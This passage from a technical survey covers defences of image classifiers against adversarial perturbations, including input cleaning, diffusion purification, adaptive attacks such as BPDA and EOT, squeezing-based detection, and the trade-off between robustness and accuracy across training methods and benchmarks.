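| Weight resets | No collapse in 4 runs | – |

"Consistent results" is a weaker claim than "no collapse" because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, which can hide a later collapse. In their comparison, for example, plain FGSM training has an AutoAttack accuracy of 37.28% with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points, although the same setup collapsed around epoch 20 in all three of Pan's runs. The random start varied much more, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs, so even at 8/255 it is not entirely safe.

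## Cleaning the input before classification

Even forms of adversarial training that need little compute require a new round of training. Preprocessing leaves the trained network unchanged and cleans each picture before classification. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the system's output for a picture x is f(g(x)). The cleaning step has to remove the attacker's changes and keep what the picture shows. Because the defender doesn't know which pictures have been altered, the step runs on all of them, and any useful detail it destroys lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) calls this loss the biggest obstacle for most defences of this kind.

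### Why FGSM is harder to clean off than it looks

A slight blur ought to cancel much of an FGSM perturbation and still leave the picture recognisable. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the same small amount, and the direction of the change often differs from one pixel to the next, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found otherwise in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They printed attacked ImageNet pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran the photos through Inception v3. In one set of tests, they used only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack and confidently misclassified after it. The table shows how many of these the network classified correctly from the photo.

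| ε | FGSM | Repeated FGSM steps | Repeated least-likely-class steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 49.5% | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| 16/255 | 5.1% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

FGSM images also survived digital changes such as blur, noise and JPEG compression better than images from the two iterative attacks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which are easily destroyed when the image is photographed.

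The size of the step probably matters too. FGSM's full step can end well past the decision boundary, while an attack that changes the input as little as possible stops just beyond it, where a slight disturbance can restore the correct classification. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes this point about the Carlini–Wagner attacks, a family of iterative methods that search for the smallest effective change. FGSM can therefore be one of the hardest attacks to remove by cleaning the input, even though it does the least damage to an undefended network.

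### JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and stores the finest patterns least precisely. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, reasoned that nearly all training photographs had been compressed this way, so compressing an attacked picture might make it resemble the training pictures again. They tested an older network, OverFeat, which correctly classified 58% of unaltered ImageNet pictures.

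| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | After JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but little of the damage from larger ones, although even the largest was barely visible.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as JPEG compression. They took the changes that compression had made to each attacked picture at ε = 1/255, shuffled them randomly across the pixels and added them back to the attacked picture. Accuracy was only 7%, so the benefit depends on the particular changes that JPEG makes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributed the benefit mainly to the loss of fine detail, and found that JPEG2000, a later format, worked better than JPEG, especially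 at high compression.

### Rounding and smoothing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used simpler operations. One reduces the number of shades. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a depth of b bits, it computes

round( v · (2ᵇ − 1) ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With 4 bits, only 16 values remain, spaced 17 apart on the 0-to-255 scale (0, 17, 34 and so on). Suppose an attacker changes each value by 4.

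| Original value | Attacked value | Original, rounded | Attacked, rounded | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| 108 | 112 | 102 | 119 | 17 |
| 120 | 116 | 119 | 119 | 0 |
| 112 | 108 | 119 | 102 | 17 |

If the change crosses the midpoint between two allowed values, rounding makes it more than four times as large. Otherwise, rounding removes it. If the original values are spread evenly, 4 in every 17 cross a midpoint and change by 17, so the average change is still 4. In a linear classifier, the rounded attack would therefore shift the logit by about as much as the original one, although the perturbation's straight-line length roughly doubles. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns in general terms that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation.

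Handwritten digits are a special case because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. With a depth of 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every other value becomes 1. An attack with ε = 0.3 can flip only values between 0.2 and 0.8, and a digit has few of those.

The other main operation is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Xu and colleagues measured these accuracies, using 100 pictures from each dataset for the attacks:

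| Data and cleaning step | FGSM, undefended | FGSM, cleaned | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 54% | 92% | 99.43% | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 15% | 21% | 94.84% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 15% | 38% | 94.84% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 1% | 5% | 69.70% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet, 3×3 median | 1% | 33% | 69.70% | 62.10% |

Accuracy on the digits is almost as high as the arithmetic predicts. On all 10,000 MNIST test digits, the 1-bit filter reached 93.03% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.3, slightly better than the 92.38% achieved by training on FGSM. On colour pictures, rounding to 4 bits hardly helps against FGSM, although it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 84% against one Carlini–Wagner attack. Smoothing recovers a minority of the pictures attacked with FGSM and lowers clean accuracy by between five and eight points.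 Xu and colleagues were surprised that their method did worst against two of the oldest attacks, FGSM and its repeated version.

### Rebuilding the picture

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, went further and built a new picture that resembles the original. Their first method keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the simplest picture z that agrees with them:

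minimise (distance between z and x at the kept pixels) + λ · TV(z)

The total variation, TV(z), is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Small speckles raise it a lot but contribute little to the picture, so the minimisation smooths them out.

The second method, image quilting, covers the picture with 5-by-5-pixel patches from a database of a million, all cut from unaltered photographs. For each position, it uses one of the patches that most closely match the original. The resulting image contains only pixels that the attacker did not alter.

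Quilting and total variation both blur or distort ordinary pictures, so Guo, Rana and colleagues retrained their networks on transformed pictures. On clean ImageNet pictures, an undefended ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, was about 76% accurate, compared with about 70% with quilting and 66% with total variation. Against FGSM perturbations with an L2 norm 6% of the picture's, the quilting network was 65.5% accurate when the attack was computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. When the attacker used the defended network's own gradients but didn't know about the transformation step, accuracy was 39.6% with quilting and 31.4% with total variation.

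A network with ensemble adversarial training scored 69.2% against FGSM, well ahead of both quilting and total variation. Against repeated FGSM steps, it scored 5.1%, while quilting scored 33.2% and total variation 41.0%. Guo, Rana and colleagues say their methods are strong because they are random and an attacker can't easily compute a gradient through them.

### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relies on randomness alone. Its system enlarges each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 arrangements and requires no training. On ImageNet pictures that all the tested networks had classified correctly, the defence lowered Inception v3's clean accuracy from 100% to 97.3%.

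| Attack on Inception v3 | No defence | Random resizing, attacker unaware | Random resizing, attack covers 21 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The last column comes from a smaller sample of 500 pictures, but most of the protection against FGSM disappeared once the attacker computed the gradient over 21 of the more than twelve thousand arrangements at once. An FGSM perturbation that works for some arrangements tends to work for the rest.

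Xie and colleagues also put the random step in front of a network trained with ensemble adversarial training. Under FGSM at ε = 10/255, the network's accuracy was 90.2% without the random step and 94.3% with it when the attacker was unaware of the step, so nearly all of the robustness came from the training. The combination finished second of 107 entries in the 2017 competition.

### Learned denoisers

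Engineers can also train a second network to clean the input. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made 210,000 attacked images from 30,000 ImageNet pictures, using FGSM and its iterative form, and trained denoisers to recover the originals pixel by pixel.

A U-net denoiser, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, removed more than 60% of the pixel-level difference at ε = 16/255, but accuracy on these pictures was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without cleaning. These figures pool one-step and four-step attacks on Inception v3. On attacks made with a different network, the U-net raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7%. It reduced clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. An older design, a denoising autoencoder, left more than twice as much pixel-level error but reached 36.7% accuracy on the first set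 of attacks. It also reduced clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%.

Liao and colleagues explain the U-net's failure by error amplification. The little that remains of the perturbation grows from layer to layer until it changes the answer, just as the full perturbation does. They therefore changed what the denoiser minimises, from the difference between pixels to the difference between the classifier's responses in one of its last layers:

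‖ f_l(cleaned picture) − f_l(original picture) ‖

where f_l is the output of layer l. The denoiser then concentrates on whatever the classifier is sensitive to. This was the denoising method that won the 2017 competition. Liao and colleagues call some of their attacks white-box, but add in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word, because the attacker knew the classifier and not the denoiser.

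### Attacking through the cleaning step

Nearly all the gains so far come from tests in which the attacker did not account for the cleaning step when computing the perturbation. Goodfellow describes security as a game in which it matters who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can usually find some preprocessing that removes the attack. The hard problem is to publish a defence that still works when the attacker responds to it.

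In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking caused by their own design. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Rounding shows the problem such an attack has to solve. The rounded value stays constant as the pixel changes and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. But cleaning changes the picture only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing when computing the slope:

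∇ₓ loss( f(g(x)) ) ≈ ∇ loss( f ) at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the real cleaning step in the forward pass and skips it only in the backward pass, a method Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many small steps.

Random defences need a different trick. One random draw gives a gradient that may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws t:

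∇ₓ E[ loss( f(t(x)) ) ] = E[ ∇ₓ loss( f(t(x)) ) ]

Xie and colleagues had thought it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 arrangements at once. With Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker doesn't need to, because a fresh sample of them at each step gives a good enough estimate of the average.

These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for both random resizing and the input transformations of Guo, Rana and colleagues, even though the attacker on ImageNet had to force each picture into a randomly chosen class, which is harder than the usual goal. By comparison, PGD adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

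These attacks took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, so the zeros don't apply to single-step attacks. An adaptive version of FGSM would have only one step to use an approximate gradient, so it would presumably leave some pictures correctly classified. Of the tests here, the 21-arrangement test comes closest to measuring this, and it removed most of the benefit.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports similar results for AI agents that read web-shop pages containing manipulated images. When the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added random noise. Each defence also lowered accuracy by about three percentage points when there was no attack.

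A fair test of a preprocessing defence therefore has several requirements:

- The attacker knows the cleaning step and attacks the whole system, f(g(x)), with the real g in the forward pass.
- If g has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes an approximation that resembles g closely.
- If g is random, the attacker averages over many draws, and the tester scores the result on new ones.
- The attack takes enough steps to stop improving, and the tester also tries attacks that use no gradients.
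- The comparison includes clean accuracy with the cleaning step switched on.

Some defences that inject random noise can pass the checklist of warning signs for masked gradients even though their apparent robustness comes from masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, and found that researchers had begun to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound.

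### Purification with diffusion models

In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed a much more powerful cleaning step. A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. To purify a picture, the system first adds noise:

x_a = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

Here x′ is the possibly attacked picture with pixel values from −1 to 1, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the picture is kept. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, as it would partway through generating a picture, and the result goes to the classifier.

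The value of a determines how much noise is added. Too little leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes image content that the model must then fill in, which may turn a cat into another animal.

The noise alone doesn't hide the perturbation, even when the noise is much larger per value. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255 and a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value, while the attacker's change shrinks to 0.06. But along the direction of the attack, the attacker's changes add up while the random noise mostly cancels, so the perturbation is still about ten times the typical noise. The protection therefore has to come from the denoising, which replaces fine patterns with ones typical of natural pictures.

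*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore a perturbed image to its original. More often, they weaken the perturbation by smoothing it into a consistent direction.

Diffusion purifiers are also hard to test fairly. The same paper explains why BPDA, which computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged, works on JPEG and simple filters but poorly on diffusion. A filter returns nearly the same image, so the approximation gives a useful gradient, but a diffusion model makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation fails. A test that relies on BPDA will therefore overestimate the defence.

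The alternative is to backpropagate through every denoising step. *NADD* (2026) notes that there can be several hundred of these, so the full gradient takes a great deal of computation, and that some earlier work left out the diffusion model's gradients altogether, which a white-box attacker would not do. Backpropagation also needs a lot of memory because it normally stores the intermediate results of every step. Newer attacks store only some of them and recompute the rest. *NADD* follows a now-common procedure, using PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random draws alongside the standard RobustBench attacks.

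*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* notes that these better tests have lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) concludes that purification methods, including diffusion-based ones, do improve robustness but are particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks that compute the gradient accurately. Early scores may therefore be well above the true robustness.

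More elaborate purifiers don't necessarily help. On the web-shop pages, robustness came from the overall amount of noise, and estimating from each picture where to add noise, or how much, brought no benefit. Purification is also slow, since every picture has to pass through the diffusion model before classification. *Keep It Real* (2025) lists slowness among the major drawbacks of purification.

### The change in output as an alarm

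Xu and colleagues did not recommend squeezing on its own as a defence. They used it to detect attacks, by comparing the network's output probabilities before cleaning (p) and after it (q):

gap = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing, so it lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a network gives a picture 95% truck, 3% cat and 2% dog, but 4% truck, 90% cat and 6% dog after smoothing. The gap is 0.91 + 0.87 + 0.04 = 1.82, which is above the threshold, so the system raises an alarm. The system runs several squeezers, such as smoothing, and compares the largest gap with the threshold. The threshold is set using only clean pictures, with the aim of raising false alarms on at most 5% of them.

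| Data | Threshold | False alarms | Successful attacks detected, all kinds | Successful FGSM attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 98.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.9% | 84.5% | 20.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.3% | 85.9% | 43.4% |

The alarm has the same weakness as the cleaning step, because there is little gap to detect if squeezing doesn't change the wrong answer. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the gap equals 2 · (1 − Σᵢ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)). If a network gives the same wrong class a probability of at least 43% before squeezing and after every squeezer, the gap is at most 1.14, too small to trigger the CIFAR-10 alarm. The maximum gap shrinks as the network's confidence in that class rises, so the detector misses high-confidence errors that persist after squeezing.

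An attacker who knows about the detector can try to cause such errors. Warren He and colleagues did so in 2017 by adding the gap to the quantity that their attack minimises. Xu and colleagues tried this attack on their own MNIST detector, and it succeeded on 68% of digits with no limit on pixel changes. When they clipped each pixel change to at most 0.3, it succeeded on 1%. The 1% figure probably understates how often an attack can succeed within that limit, because this attack did not search for solutions within it.

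Making the cut-off of the 1-bit filter random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but it rose to 46.5% when the attacker targeted three cut-offs together.

### Confidence in the errors that remain

Cleaning the input doesn't change the classifier's weights or softmax, so nothing in the method makes the remaining errors less confident. Measurements of that confidence are scarce. Dziugaite and colleagues describe the errors that remain after JPEG compression as "incorrect yet confident", but their table gives the average probability of the class the network chose for the original image. At ε = 1/255, this was 61% before the attack, 13% after it and 41% after compression. At ε = 10/255, it was 4% after the attack, both with and without compression. These figures don't show how confident the network was in its wrong answers, because the rest of the probability could have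 gone to one wrong class or been spread over many.

Xu and colleagues report confidence under attack only for inputs that have not been cleaned. It averaged 93.9% on MNIST, 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on ImageNet for FGSM, compared with 99.6%, 95.3% and 99.7% for repeated FGSM steps. After squeezing, they report accuracy and detection rates instead. Guo, Rana and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, also judge their defences by accuracy.

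If a system averages its output probabilities over several random versions of a picture, as the cropping defence of Guo, Rana and colleagues does, its confidence can't exceed the average confidence on the individual versions. Suppose the classifier gives one class 95% on 18 of 30 versions and a different class 95% on the other 12. The averaged confidence is then below 60%, which is a useful sign of doubt. An attacker can try to counter this by averaging over the same random versions to find a perturbation that fools all of them. If the attack succeeds, the versions agree on the wrong class and the confidence is high again.

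## What robustness costs in accuracy

Cleaning the input lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and adversarial training usually lowers it more. For CIFAR-10, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, list a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after training on PGD. There are exceptions, such as the MNIST network from 2014 whose clean accuracy improved slightly with FGSM training. But the loss is common enough that many researchers think robustness and accuracy conflict. They disagree about the cause:

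- The conflict may lie in the data. In that case no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however many pictures it learns from.
- It may come from limited data. A classifier with both properties exists, but the training set is too small to pin it down.
- It may come from the training method. The pictures contain enough information, but current losses, network designs and optimisers fail to use it.

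All three can be partly right, and the answer may differ between datasets. Most experiments on the question use PGD training. The best evidence on single-step methods comes from a benchmark published in 2026.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the conflict is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a simple dataset with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

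x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + random noise with a standard deviation of 1

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average almost always points to the wrong class. The same change can't flip the sign of the reliable feature, which is +1 or −1.

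| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% |

No cleverer combination of the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error rate

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

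The factor of 19 arises because a classifier can't distinguish between two kinds of input. In 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features are right. In 95% of attacked inputs, the reliable feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak features. The reliable and weak features disagree in the same way in both cases, so for each percentage point of clean accuracy the classifier gains by trusting the weak features, it loses 19 points under attack.

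More training data doesn't help, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the true probabilities. The result depends heavily on the attacker's budget, though. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features still has a mean of 0.02y and gives the right class 97.7% of the time, which is better than the reliable feature. The argument applies to real pictures only if the budget is large compared with the differences between classes.

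### Splitting the robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an exact identity. An attacker succeeds on a picture if the network already gets it wrong, or if the network gets it right but some allowed change flips the answer. Therefore

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the error rate on clean pictures. The boundary error is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

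Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

loss(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of loss(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean picture and x′ is any picture within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. This pushes the decision boundary away from the pictures. TRADES searches for x′ with a multi-step attack, which takes ten steps on CIFAR-10.

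The weight 1/λ sets the balance. These are the results for two large CIFAR-10 networks under PGD-20:

| Weight 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

The heavier weight raises natural error by 3.7 points and lowers boundary error by 11.2 points. The measured boundary error is a lower bound because PGD may miss some damaging changes.

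The identity doesn't imply that one error must rise when the other falls. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example where this happens. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it is more robust. If the stripes were much wider than the attacker's reach, with gaps between them, both errors could be zero.

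### Are the classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real pictures resemble the narrow stripes by measuring the smallest distance in the maximum norm between training pictures of different classes. An attacker can turn two such pictures into the same image only if they are 2ε or less apart.

| Data | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance |
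|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures leave out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. MNIST digits would stay separate even at the more common perturbation budget of 0.3.

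If classes are this far apart, a perfect and fully robust classifier exists: one that measures how far a picture is from the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. On CIFAR-10, an attacked picture would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image classification. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the noise makes the classes overlap.

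The classifier in this proof requires access to every possible picture of a cat, which no training set contains. With only 50,000 examples, a new cat may well be nearer to some training dog than to any training cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only datasets, not the full range of possible pictures. They also present demonstration networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, which shows that a neural network can represent such a solution.

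Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get much of their accuracy from weak features, which robust training stops them from using. The relabelling experiment behind the "non-robust features" account supports this argument. The distances in the table are good evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness on these datasets, but they don't show that anyone can train the ideal classifier.

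Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods, mainly because robust networks generalise badly. Under a PGD-10 attack, their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for an ordinary network.

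Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed these gaps. On SVHN it raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its PGD-10 accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 it raised a TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%, but its clean accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%, still about nine points below ordinary training. These results show that a better method can improve both accuracies at once. However, one would also expect too little data to produce a large gap between training and test accuracy, so the results don't show which of the two explanations is right.

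### What more data changes

Training a network on attacked pictures can make it less accurate on clean ones, even when the labels are correct. Raghunathan and colleagues show how this can happen in linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features.

Suppose there are three features and the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with correct value 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and training selects the one with the smallest length, (0, 0, 1). Now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), also with correct value 1. The shortest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The first weight has moved from 0 to ½, closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to ½.

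If the second feature varies ten times as much as the first (variances of 10 and 1), the average squared error on new inputs rises:

before: 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1

after: 1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75

A third example, (1, −1, 0), would set all the weights to their true values and bring the error to zero. The damage occurs only when there are too few examples to determine the model.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training shrank as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and began to hurt it as the set grew. The two findings may reflect the same trend at different training set sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a theoretical model by Min and others in which the gap first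 widens and then closes as the training set grows, provided the attacker is weak enough.

Labelled pictures are scarce, so they also tested a method called robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large number of unlabelled pictures. A second network then trains adversarially on these and the original pictures together. With 500,000 unlabelled pictures, ten for every labelled one, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

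| Training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

For PGD training, the extra pictures raised both accuracies, by 4.5 and 12.7 points. This is the strongest support for the limited-data explanation. Ordinary training also benefits from extra pictures, so the fair comparison is between networks that both have them. In that comparison, PGD training reduced accuracy by 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training eliminates this loss of accuracy for linear regression, assuming unlimited unlabelled data.

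### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Engineers can control how much clean accuracy they give up, whatever causes the loss. They can change the share of clean pictures in each training batch. Training on clean pictures teaches the network to use any pattern that predicts the class, while training on attacked ones penalises patterns that a small change can reverse. Engineers can also change the perturbation budget ε used in training. A larger ε lets the attack reverse more patterns, so the network has fewer to rely on.

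Tsipras and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10. They trained networks on PGD examples and tested each one at the perturbation budget used in its training. Their network trained without adversarial examples had 92.2% accuracy on clean images.

| Budget | Clean, half the batch attacked | Clean, all attacked | Robust, half the batch attacked | Robust, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
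| 4/255 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, mixing clean images into training raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. At 2/255, the mix had little effect. The budget affected clean accuracy more than the mix did. The *SORA* experiments with N-FGSM showed the same pattern for single-step training.

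The weight in TRADES works in a similar way, with diminishing returns. On a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured the following:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gained less than half a point. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the same range of weights.

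### Single-step methods under equal conditions

Published results for single-step methods are hard to compare, because researchers use different networks, schedules and data. The FastAT Benchmark from Pan and Yao removes most of these differences. It covers more than twenty methods, trains the same ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on both CIFAR datasets, allows no outside data and averages three random seeds. The budget is 8/255. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

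| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 1,824 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 2,876 s |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 38.3% | 2,121 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

FGSM-RS-CS adds a smoothness penalty to the random start, GAT uses an extra loss term to guide the attack, and SSAT checks several points along the FGSM step.

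How much accuracy these defences appear to lose in exchange for robustness depends largely on the method. LIET beats plain FGSM by more than eleven points on clean images and nearly thirteen under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao find a pronounced trade-off on all three datasets and name SSAT and GAT among the methods with high clean accuracy and poor robustness. That description fits SSAT, but on CIFAR-10 GAT ranks eighth of 21 under AutoAttack, less than a point behind LIET, and its clean accuracy is 4.4 points higher than LIET's.

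SSAT also shows that a weaker test can understate the loss in accuracy. It trailed LIET by 4.5 points under PGD-50 (51.5% against 56.0%), but by 11.7 points under AutoAttack.

Whether single-step training matches PGD depends on whether the PGD network uses weight averaging. FGSM-RS-CS clearly beats PGD without averaging and takes about a quarter of the time. With averaging, PGD has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the benchmark, half a point above LIET, but takes 2.7 times as long as LIET. Averaging raised PGD's robust accuracy by six points and lowered its clean accuracy by three, so it also trades clean accuracy for robustness.

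The contrast is sharper on CIFAR-100, where GAT reached 65.5% clean accuracy and 22.1% under AutoAttack, while LIET reached 50.5% and 26.6%. GAT therefore makes fewer errors overall unless attackers alter more than about 77% of the images. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the self-training table makes fewer errors than the PGD-trained one (both trained without extra images) unless attackers alter more than about 15%. These comparisons treat all errors as equally bad, but errors under attack may do more harm than ordinary ones.

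Whether GAT or LIET ranks higher depends on how clean and robust accuracy are averaged. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, on which GAT scores higher, 43.8 to 38.6. On the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower of the two figures, LIET scores higher, 34.9 to 33.0. For many purposes, another single-step method, FGSM-PGI, is more attractive than either. It had 56.6% clean accuracy, six points more than LIET, and 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a third of a point less.

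The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation result, which partly hides collapses. Pan later counted 11 of them in the released CIFAR-10 runs. This rule may also explain plain FGSM's low clean accuracy, because its best checkpoint probably dates from before the collapse around epoch 20, when the network had done only a fraction of its training.

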